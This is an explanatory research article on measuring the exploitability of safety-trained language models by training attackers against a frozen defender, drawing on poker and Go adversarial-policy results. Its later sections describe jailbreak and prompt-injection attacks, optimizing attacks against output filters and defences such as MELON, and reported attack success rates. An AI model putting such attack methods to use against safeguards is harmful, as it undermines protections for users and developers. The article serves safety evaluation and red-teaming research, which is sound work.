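# Estimating the exploitability of safety-trained language models by training new attackers against them

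## What exploitability means for a game player and for a language model

In game theory, a player's exploitability is how much it loses, on average, to the opponent best suited to beating it, compared with what sound play would have secured. Researchers have long used this measure to grade poker programs, and now use the same idea to test the safety of language models. An evaluator holds a finished model fixed, trains or searches for an attacker to make it misbehave, and measures how often the attacker succeeds. The result is an estimate, sometimes a poor one, of what the best possible attacker could do.

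### Best responses and the value of a game

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses. Two examples are poker with two players and rock-paper-scissors played for one point. A policy, often called a strategy, gives the probability of each available action in every situation a player can face. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy for it consists of three probabilities. A poker policy needs probabilities for every combination of the player's private cards, the public cards and the bets so far.

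Write $u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses policy $\pi_1$ and player 2 uses $\pi_2$. Suppose player 1 has to commit to a policy and player 2 may study it before choosing. A policy that does at least as well against $\pi_1$ as any other is a best response to it, written $b(\pi_1)$; there may be several. A cautious player 1 picks the policy whose result against its own best response is as good as possible. In finite two-player zero-sum games it makes no difference who commits first, because both orders lead to the same number:

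$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} u_1(\pi_1, \pi_2) = v_1^*$$

This number is the value of the game for player 1, and player 2's value is its negative.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which each policy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium policies are exactly those that guarantee a player at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. This guarantee does not carry over to games with more players or with payoffs that are only partly opposed.

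Most players fall short of equilibrium, and exploitability measures by how much. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, define it for a player $i$ as the value of the game minus what the policy earns against its best response:

$$\varepsilon_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - u_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i))$$

Exploitability is never negative, and it is zero only for a policy that guarantees the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), a paper on an algorithm for finding equilibria, gives the same definition in matrix form.

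### A worked example

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock half of the time and loses to scissors a fifth of the time, so the player's average score is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The player averages 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 against constant rock and 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 against constant scissors. If the opponent mixes the three actions, the player's average score is a weighted average of these results, so no mixture can do better for the opponent than always playing paper, which is the best response.

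The game has the same rules for both players, so its value is 0, and a player can guarantee that value by choosing each action a third of the time. The exploitability of the 0.5/0.3/0.2 policy is therefore 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3 points per game.

That figure belongs to one policy. To grade a whole set of policies, one for each player, researchers add up what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give the sum under the name NashConv:

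$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} u_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - u_i(\pi) \Big]$$

$\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except player $i$. If both players use the 0.5/0.3/0.2 policy, they tie on average, and either could gain 0.3 by switching to always playing paper, so NashConv is 0.6.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the two players' exploitabilities add up to NashConv, because the players' values are equal and opposite and cancel from the sum (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020, *Approximate Exploitability*). One can therefore compute NashConv without knowing the value of the game, whereas computing a single player's exploitability requires that value, which in a large game is as hard to find as perfect play.

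Authors differ on what to call these numbers and whether to divide them. Lanctot and colleagues note that NashConv, undivided, is called exploitability in the two-player setting. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, also use both words for the undivided sum. But *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library for learning in games, defines exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, as do Timbers and colleagues. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) likewise averages over the two players. The pair of rock-paper-scissors players above therefore has an exploitability of 0.6 under some papers' definitions and 0.3 under others'. Published exploitabilities can be compared directly only if they use the same formula, and *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), an attempt to reproduce published results,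 had to convert the original figures to one measure before comparing them. The single-player shortfall is the version that carries over to language models, because only one of the two players is being tested there.

### Why match results do not reveal it

The obvious way to judge a player, counting its wins against others, can miss a weakness that none of those opponents exploits. The rock-heavy player, for example, beats an opponent who always plays rock and one who always plays scissors, and it ties on average with an equilibrium player. A tournament among these players would not reveal that it loses 0.3 points per game to an opponent who always plays paper.

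An equilibrium player is an especially poor probe of exploitability, because its policy limits its own losses but isn't designed to exploit an opponent's mistakes. Timbers and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where uniform random play only ties on average with a player who always chooses rock, although always choosing paper would win every game. They also matched a near-equilibrium program against a more exploitable one, produced by a standard learning algorithm, in two small games. The near-equilibrium program won about 30% of the maximum possible in Leduc poker, a simplified poker with a six-card deck, and 87% in Liar's Dice. Because this share varies between games, no fixed correction can convert a match result into an exploitability.

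The first large-scale evidence came from poker. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9.17 × 10^17 game states, and the standard best-response calculation visits each of them once, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Developers therefore ranked their programs by tournament. Johanson and colleagues found shortcuts that cut the calculation to little more than a day on 72 processors, and applied them to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The table shows each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, and its exact exploitability, both in milliblinds per game. A milliblind is a thousandth of the larger forced bet.

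| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

A professional's rule of thumb is to aim to win at least 50, and a program that folds every hand has an exploitability of 750. Rockhopper finished first with more than twice the exploitability of a program it barely beat. PULPO lost only 9 to Rockhopper, but a best response to PULPO would win 399, more than half of what the always-folding program loses. PULPO also won the competition's other event, which rewarded taking as much as possible from the field. It was designed to accept exploitability in return for better results against weak opponents, so its high exploitability and its strong competition results are both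 accurate measures of different things.

The figures in the right-hand column come from a best-response calculation that uses the program's entire policy, and Johanson and colleagues thought it unlikely that an opponent without that knowledge could win as much.

### Freezing one player

Many games are far too large even for the accelerated calculation. No-limit Texas hold'em, for example, has around 10^160 decision points. The remaining option is to learn a response by playing.

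The usual tool is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and shifts its policy toward the actions that led to higher rewards. This works most reliably when the environment behaves consistently, which it doesn't if an opponent is learning at the same time. In rock-paper-scissors, if the learner settles on paper, the opponent starts playing scissors more often, and what the learner found out about paper no longer holds.

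Freezing the opponent removes the difficulty. Against the frozen 0.5/0.3/0.2 player, rock scores −0.1 on average, paper +0.3 and scissors −0.2. These averages never change, so a learner that tries each move often enough will end up choosing paper. In a longer game, the frozen player's choices become another source of chance, like the shuffle of the deck. Lanctot and colleagues describe the result as a form of Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker in an environment where the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next. Any reinforcement learning algorithm built for one agent will then run on it without change.

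The learner may of course stop short of the true best response. Whatever policy it reaches can earn no more, on average, than the best response would, so its winnings are a lower bound on what the frozen player stands to lose. How loose the bound is depends on the learner. One that had somehow never tried paper would settle on rock, lose 0.1 per game, and leave the impression that the frozen player was safe. (In small games with a known answer, the learned responses of Timbers and colleagues recovered most of it.)

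Timbers and colleagues caution that a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, since a best response beats both every time. They suggest also looking at how much training the learner needed to find the win.

### Language models as players

A language model is a policy because it assigns probabilities to the possible replies to any text it receives. In a safety test, the defender is the model together with any filters or other safeguards around it. The attacker is the person, program or other model that produces inputs meant to make the defender fail.

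In safety training, developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, describe two common approaches. In one, people collect harmful prompts and developers fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) to refuse them or answer them safely. In the other, an automatic method generates attacking prompts and developers train the model against them, often in alternating rounds. Paulus and colleagues note that a model trained on a fixed set of prompts remains vulnerable to attacks that the set does not contain.

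Jailbreaks and prompt injections recur in this literature. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) uses "jailbreak" for an attack by the user, who tries to get output that the model's designer meant to prevent. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by planting instructions in material that the model will process, such as a web page or an email. These instructions divert the model from what the user wanted, perhaps into sending out private data.

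Attackers also differ in what they can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish white-box access from two grades of black-box access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and internal states, and can compute how any change in the input would alter the output. In the more generous grade of black-box access, the attacker submits inputs and sees the scores the model gives to possible outputs. In the stricter grade, the attacker sees only the finished text. The exact poker calculation above was white-box. A threat model states what the attacker knows, what it may change and what resources it may use, and a best response is defined only relative to a threat model.

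The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which an attacker succeeds, as judged by a program, another model or a person. Papers vary in what they count. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026), which trains a small model to attack another, reports a rate per prompt instead of per request: the share of 1,024 generated prompts that drew a response with a toxicity score above 0.5. An attacker could score 100% on this measure by rewriting one successful prompt 1,024 times, even though it had found only one weakness.

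### Carrying the measure over

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats the contest as a zero-sum game. The attacker proposes a prompt, the defender replies, and a reward model (a model trained to grade responses) scores the exchange between −1 and 1. The defender's payoff is this score, and the attacker's is its negative. The paper proves that if a bare refusal scores zero, a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt. The defender can always refuse, so its equilibrium payoff is at least zero. If some prompt drew a negative score, the attacker could gain by switching to it, which an equilibrium rules out.

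"Safe" here means scored as safe by the reward model. The theorem applies to a defender that has reached equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues concede is hard to achieve exactly. How far any actual model is from equilibrium is an open question, and exploitability is the natural measure of that distance.

Paulus and colleagues object to the zero-sum form. If the attacker's reward is simply the reverse of the defender's, an attacker can win by reducing the defender to gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer. They reward their attacker on harmful requests for actual compliance instead, and the game stops being zero-sum. The objection matters for training more than for measurement. An evaluator is free to score one event only: the attacker gets 1 if the judge finds that the defender complied with a harmful request and 0 if not, and the defender gets the negative of that.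 This game is zero-sum by construction. Its value is also known, because a model that refuses everything concedes nothing, so the value is 0. The defender's exploitability then equals the success rate of the best attacker that the threat model allows, which is its worst-case vulnerability:

$$\text{ASR}(A, D) \le \max_{A' \in \mathcal{A}} \text{ASR}(A', D)$$

Here $D$ is the defender, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of allowed attackers, and $A$ is the attacker the evaluator found. With this simplification, a useless model gets a perfect score, so helpfulness needs a separate test. The simplification also leaves out the attacker's half of NashConv.

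The right-hand side is what Nasr and colleagues mean when they argue that a defence should be judged by how it stands up to the strongest possible attacker, one that adapts to the defence and has ample computing power. Running a fixed list of known attack prompts against a new model is closer to a poker tournament, because it measures how the model fares against those particular opponents.

The procedure from games therefore transfers almost unchanged. The evaluator freezes the model, optimizes an attacker against it, and reports the attacker's success. *MAGIC* (2026), which alternates between training a language-model attacker and defender, already freezes the defender during each attacker update, then unfreezes it. An evaluation instead keeps the defender frozen throughout and trains the attacker until the budget runs out.

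*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trained attackers by reinforcement learning against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best attacker, a 14-billion-parameter model that attacks over several turns of conversation, reached an ASR of 90 to 91% on each of two benchmarks. By the inequality above, GPT-4.1's worst-case vulnerability on those requests is at least about 90%, given the paper's judge and access rules. A result of 5% would have been much harder to interpret, because either a robust model or a badly trained attacker could produce it.

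## How close learned attackers come when the true answer is known

A learned attacker gives a lower bound on exploitability, but the bound is of little use if it is very loose. The search gap is the difference between what the best possible attacker would achieve and what the best attacker found achieved. Nobody can measure this gap directly for a language model, because the true best response is unknown. In a small game, a computer can calculate the best response exactly, which makes the gap easy to measure.

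The exact calculation works backward from the end of the game. At the responder's last decision, the program lists every hand the frozen player could hold, weights each by how likely that player was to reach that point with it, and averages the payoff of each available action across those hands. It keeps the best action, uses its average payoff as the position's value, and moves one decision earlier. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses exact best responses to evaluate a learning algorithm on five benchmark games. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) provides exact calculations for five large games and uses them across 7,000 training runs.

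That work used an exact attacker to test players. Timbers and colleagues instead tested how much of a player's exploitability a learned attacker could find, using players whose exploitability they already knew.

### Local best response

They started from a simpler poker method that involves no learning. Lisý and Bowling (2016) developed it in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* to test programs for no-limit Texas hold'em, where the exact calculation is infeasible. Their attacker, called local best response, plays ordinary hands against the program, except that it can look up what the program would do with any private cards.

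At the start of a hand, the attacker treats every pair of cards the program could hold as equally likely. After each action by the program, the attacker uses Bayes' rule to compute the exact probability of each pair. It multiplies the pair's previous probability by the probability that the program would have acted that way with those cards, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The shortcut comes when the attacker has to act. It assumes that after its own action nobody will bet again, and it computes its chance $w$ of winning by dealing out every possible set of remaining public cards. Folding is worth 0. If the pot is $P$ and staying in costs $c$, calling is worth

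$$U(\text{call}) = wP - (1-w)c$$

For a raise of $a$, the attacker first looks up how often the program would fold, $f$, and then recomputes its chance of winning against only those hands that would not fold, $w'$:

$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\big[w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\big]$$

The attacker takes the option with the highest value. Suppose the pot is 10 chips, staying in costs nothing, and the attacker would win 45% of the time. Checking is worth 4.5 chips. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time, and the attacker would win only 25% of the hands where it doesn't fold, the bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5 chips, so the attacker bets.

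Local best response is a legal way to play poker, so it can't win more on average than the true best response, but it can win much less. Lisý and Bowling tested it against a policy that always calls, for which they could work out the best response by hand. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out, then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. With stacks of 200 big blinds (the larger forced bet), that means betting on half of the hands and winning three quarters of those bets, for 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.25) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34, because it bet everything as soon as it was ahead and later cards sometimes put it behind. It did better with fewer options, winning 49 when it had to check or call through the first two rounds and the full 50 when it could bet only in the last round.

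The same effect was stronger against real poker programs. With 56 bet sizes available from the start, local best response won 619 milliblinds per hand from Hyperborean 2013, a competition program, but it won 5,062 when restricted to calling in the first two rounds. Even this crude attacker showed that all four competition programs tested would lose more than 3,180 milliblinds per hand to a best response, over four times what they would lose by folding every hand. Matches among the top three programs of 2016, two of which were in the test, had been decided by less than 24 milliblinds per hand.

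The most worrying result came from a fifth program, which distinguished every possible hand but had learned to play with only a few bet sizes. Within those bet sizes, an exact best response wins 90 milliblinds per hand, but local best response lost 536. Someone who saw only the local best response result might have thought the program was very hard to exploit. When given 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403, but this tests a different threat model because the attacker could make bets that the program had never trained on.

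*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) gives a contrived example of a related blind spot, in which an opponent who hears "please let me win" gives up $d+1$ moves later. An attacker that looks $d$ moves ahead and assumes sound play after that will never discover this weakness.

### Learning the response instead

Timbers and colleagues kept the exact card probabilities and replaced the other two parts of the method. A deeper search takes the place of the single step of look-ahead, and a neural network trained on games against the frozen player takes the place of the assumption that betting stops. They call the algorithm ISMCTS-BR. It adapts the search method of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. At each of its turns the attacker runs many simulations of how the game might continue:

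1. It samples the frozen player's hidden cards from the exact probabilities.
2. It plays forward from the current position. On its own turns it favours actions that have scored well so far, along with actions that the network recommends but the search has seldom tried. On the frozen player's turns it draws an action from that player's actual policy.
3. When it reaches a situation that is not yet in its search tree, it adds the situation and takes the network's estimate of the final payoff. If the game has ended, it uses the real payoff. It then updates the running averages along the path.
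4. After a set number of simulations, it chooses its real move according to how often the search tried each action.

The finished games train the network. If $v$ is the payoff that the network predicted, $z$ the payoff that followed, $p(a)$ the probability that the network gave to action $a$, and $q(a)$ the share of simulations that tried it, training reduces

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a q(a)\log p(a) + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

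The first term improves the payoff estimates. The second moves the network's recommendations toward the search's results, so that the next search starts from better recommendations. The third keeps the network's weights $\theta$ small. Since all the games are against one opponent, the payoff estimates can come to reflect mistakes that this opponent makes much later in the game than the search reaches.

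The method requires a separate training run for every player tested. Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU v4 chips to play the games and four older TPUs to train the network. Milec and colleagues rule the method out for responding to a new opponent in real time for this reason, but an evaluator who has weeks available doesn't need a real-time response.

### How much the two methods recovered

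In small games, the learned attacker won nearly as much as an exact best response. Against a player that picks legal moves at random, it won 98% as much in Leduc poker, 95 to 97% in three small versions of the bidding game Goofspiel, and 96 to 99% on four small maps of the pursuit game Scotland Yard. Random players are easy to exploit, so Timbers and colleagues also tested the attacker against policies from CFR+, an equilibrium-finding algorithm that they stopped after ten iterations, while the policies were still exploitable. Against these policies, the attacker won between 94.9% and 99.9% as much as an exact best response across seven games.

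The two methods can be compared on limit Texas hold'em, which is much larger but still has a known answer. The figures are in milliblinds per hand, summed over both seats.

| Frozen policy | Exact best response | Learned attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 (100%) | 1,500 (100%) |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
| Random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

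Neither method is better against every policy. Local best response does slightly better against the policy that always calls, because its assumption about the rest of the hand is true of that policy. Against random play the assumption is wrong, and local best response misses a third of the available winnings.

The learned attacker fell further short in no-limit hold'em. Timbers and colleagues trained it against a reconstruction of Slumbot, one of the competition programs that Lisý and Bowling had tested. The attacker won 1,259 milliblinds per hand, more than the 763 that local best response had won with 56 bet sizes from the first round. But local best response had won 4,020 when it called through the first two rounds and then chose among folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. The learned attacker had those same four actions in every round, so it could in principle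 have played the same way. If the reconstruction is faithful, the attacker won less than a third of what was possible, so recovering 95% in a small game evidently doesn't guarantee a similar result in a large one.

The true answer isn't known for Go, where Timbers and colleagues tested two versions of AlphaZero that differed in how they had learned to evaluate positions. One version beat the other in about 77% of their games, yet the attacker won roughly 40% of its games against this stronger version and only 20% against the weaker. When the attacker trained on a curriculum, facing AlphaZero first with one simulation per move and then with 10, 50 and so on up to 800, its win rate rose to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, interpret the same results as 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% with 800 simulations. The original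 estimates of 40% and 20% were therefore probably far too low, and they don't reliably show that the weaker version was harder to exploit.

### New attackers against KataGo

Wang and colleagues used a similar method against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They froze KataGo and trained a new network on the attacker's own moves in games against it. During its search, the attacker used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. A network that starts from random weights loses nearly every game to a strong opponent and learns slowly, so training began against early, weaker versions of KataGo and later increased how much KataGo could search. Researchers measure that search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move.

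The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the attacker took 20.4 days on a single V100 GPU, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker found positions in which KataGo would pass too early. The attacker then passed as well, ending the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go.

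Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the patched version, and it won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. An evaluation using only the first attacker would therefore have wrongly judged the defence successful. The new attacker also won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture. Training the new attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues estimate was 14% of KataGo's training compute.

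Nobody can compute the best response to KataGo, but in settings where an attacker wins almost every game, the search gap must be close to zero. A tournament would be least likely to include these attackers, since both lose to human amateurs. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting either weakness. A Go expert on the team later learned the ring strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

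### The defended versions

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions where the ring attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against two of the retrained versions and against two defended programs of their own. One of their own programs had been through nine rounds of training in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The other used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its reading of the board from small neighbourhoods, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

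| Frozen player | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
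| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All three defences failed against new attackers, though the first two clearly made the attacker's job harder. The attacker behind the top row used a new trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The others used variants of the ring. The 467% in the bottom row looks odd because the transformer had only a short training run and because the compute figures include every earlier network that an attacker grew out of. The extra training needed to adapt the old attacker to the transformer cost less than the transformer itself. (On the same accounting, Tseng and colleagues put the original ring attacker at 10% of KataGo's training compute instead of 14%.)

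None of these attackers started from random weights. Most began as ring attackers and adapted, so their success is better evidence of what an adversary can do when it already knows the old exploit than when it has to discover it. The attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round program is a partial exception, because it started from an early network that had not yet learned the ring strategy and later learned a version of it.

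That same attacker also shows that a single attempt can be misleading. When the nine-round program searched 4,096 visits per move, the attacker's win rate levelled off at 4%, which on its own would look like strong evidence of robustness. But a different attacker won 59% of games against the same frozen program at the same setting. Earlier in the nine rounds, three intermediate programs also seemed to hold up well against the attackers trained to beat them. The final attacker could beat all three, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

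### What the effort to find an exploit adds

Timbers and colleagues advise looking at training effort as well as the final score, and their experiment in Leduc poker supports this. They trained their attacker against a policy that always folds, whose exploitability is 1, and against one produced by seven iterations of CFR+, whose exploitability is 1.01. Although the two policies are almost equally exploitable, the attacker needed much more training to exploit the CFR+ policy.

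Tseng and colleagues turn this into a measure called training-compute robustness, which is the least compute needed to train an attacker that wins a chosen share of games while using no more compute per move than the frozen player. Training an attacker to beat the original KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits took 2,223 GPU-days. The attacker that won 59% of games against the nine-round program at the same setting took 7,337 GPU-days, including the training of the networks it started from. Both figures are upper bounds on the least compute needed, since a better training method might reach the same win rates with less.

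## Defining the defender, the attacker's powers and a successful attack

Before training an attacker against a language model, researchers have to define what the attacker and defender may each do and what counts as a successful attack. Two sensible sets of definitions can give very different success rates for the same model. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to state what makes a reply a success, which distribution the harmful requests come from, and what resources, information and constraints the attacker has. They argue that many published comparisons use attack success rates measured under different definitions.

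### What stays frozen

The defender can be a bare model or the whole product, including its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and any filters on inputs and outputs. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) tests only bare models, not systems such as commercial chatbots. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections. In one automated exercise, its success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. Wallace and colleagues note that even this rate overstates what a real attacker would achieve, because the exercise left out the protections around the deployed model.

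A filter that replaces some replies with refusals can't raise the worst-case vulnerability. To measure how much the filter lowers it, an evaluator has to attack the model and filter together. Replaying attacks that worked on the model alone overstates the filter's protection, because nobody optimized them against the filter. Nasr and colleagues gave their search the filter's confidence score after each attempt, and reached success rates above 90% against three filters and 71% against a fourth.

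Sampling settings belong to the defender too. A language model usually picks each next token (a word or piece of a word) at random from its predicted probabilities, and the temperature controls how often it strays from the likeliest option. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models, under each of 49 sampling settings. A single reply counted as a success about 20% of the time, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one success among the 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures had lowered the chance of success on many requests while lifting others from practically zero to slightly above it. A request with success probability $p$ per try yields at least one success in $K$ tries with probability

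$$1-(1-p)^K$$

which is already 39% for $p = 0.01$ and $K = 49$. Temperature therefore matters much more to an evaluator who allows 49 attempts than to one who allows a single attempt.

Reasoning models also have a setting for how much they think before answering, similar to KataGo's visits per move. Wallace and colleagues tested all their models at roughly the same high setting.

### What the attacker may know, change and spend

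Nasr and colleagues' three grades of access don't cover every case. The attacker in *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* can alter the outputs of the model's internal layers while it runs, but can't compute gradients (how the output would change with small changes to the input or the weights). *SoK* (2026) allows both white-box and black-box attackers but rules out fine-tuning the model and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that some published attacks need to change the system prompt, which is less realistic for deployed systems.

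Paulus and colleagues show how much access to the defender can matter by running three established attacks on the same frozen models. In PAIR and TAP, a language model rewrites the prompt based on the defender's replies. GCG uses the defender's gradients to choose an often unreadable string of tokens. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.0 | 48.8 | 61.6 |
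| Qwen2.5-7B, Liu and colleagues' training | 37.2 | 40.3 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Paulus and colleagues' training | 7.2 | 10.0 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 42.5 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues' training | 23.7 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Paulus and colleagues' training | 9.1 | 12.8 | 24.4 |

The Qwen model with Liu and colleagues' training is five times as vulnerable to PAIR as the one with Paulus and colleagues' training, but the two are about equally vulnerable to GCG. Paulus and colleagues aimed to defend only against readable attacks, and suggest using a filter for improbable text to catch unreadable ones. Whether 10% or 25% is the fairer figure for their Qwen model depends partly on whether such a filter counts as part of the defender and whether the attacker may optimize against it.

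Limits on an attacker's input rule out some attacks, while limits on access only make attacks harder to find. An attacker who may edit only one email cannot attack through any other channel. An attacker who sees only text could in principle send any string that a gradient-based search would find, but would have a harder time finding it. An evaluator can therefore use gradients to look for weaknesses in a model that real attackers can reach only through a text box. If the resulting prompt fits in the text box and works there, it gives a lower bound on what a text-only attacker could achieve, but does not show how long that attacker would take to find it.

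Threat models also differ in how much contact the attacker may have with the defender. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) allows the attacker only one message to the defender, but lets it consult other models while preparing that message. The attacker in *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) may revise its prompt after each reply, up to a fixed number of queries. An evaluator should state how many queries the attacker may use while searching and how many attempts count toward the final result.

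Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two attacks being compared on different numbers of tries. One paper reported a success rate of 89% for its new attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG. The new attack could draw 392 replies per request and submit the most promising, while GCG's score was based on one reply. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to a Llama 2 model with no attack, 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

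The last choice is whether the attacker knows how the defence works. MELON protects an agent (a model that acts through tools such as email or a web browser) by running it twice. In the second run, MELON replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the retrieved material, and it raises an alarm if the agent repeats any action from the first run. Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how MELON works and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

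Giving the attacker another power can never lower the worst-case vulnerability, because the attacker doesn't have to use it, but the measured success rate can still fall. In poker, for example, local best response won less when it was also allowed to bet in the early rounds.

### Attacks that no real adversary could make

An attacker trained to win may exploit any power that the test software allows, even an unrealistic one. Someone who plants text on a web page, for example, controls part of that page but not the search tool that the defender uses to find it. Wallace and colleagues therefore let their attacker change only one tool response (such as a single search result) or a few ordinary files. It cannot change privileged files, such as the one holding the user's standing instructions. The software typically inserts the attack at a position fixed in advance, and may require it to match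 the format of the data it replaces or stay within a certain length. An attacker that replaces an image has to preserve the facts that the user's question depends on, because the defender cannot do its task without them.

Programs and language models check these rules, and an attack that breaks one scores 0 rather than being discarded. Discarding invalid attacks would favour an attacker that breaks the rules whenever it is likely to lose. For example, if 40 of an attacker's 100 attacks are invalid and 30 succeed, its success rate is 30% when the invalid attacks count as failures and 50% when they are discarded.

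Wallace and colleagues add two rules for jailbreaks. They reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the reply gives the user nothing materially new. They also reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation. This second rule makes sense in training, where it keeps the attacker from exploiting flaws in the scorer, but it is harder to justify when estimating worst-case vulnerability. A real adversary can enter any prompt, including the unreadable strings that GCG produces.

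The rules give the attacker more information than a real attacker would have. GPT-Red often sees the defender's token probabilities, which somebody planting text on a web page would not see.

### Harmful requests and the payoff

A success rate depends on which requests are in the set. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the set of 160 mentioned above, whose creators meant each request to violate the usage policies of major AI companies. Without any attack, the requests had originally produced success rates between 31% and 52%, depending on the model, partly because many were harmless. One was a question about the subscription model of adult websites. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. Each answer to a harmless request raises a model's measured vulnerability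 without showing that the model is unsafe.

A binary payoff needs a threshold, and *MAGIC* sets a strict one by treating replies labelled "controversial" as harmful. Wallace and colleagues instead grade jailbreaks by how close the reply comes to a maximally harmful answer. If ten replies each score 0.4 out of 1, the graded average is 0.4, but none would count as a success under a binary rule with a cut-off of 0.5. Judges' mistakes can also bias the result in either direction.

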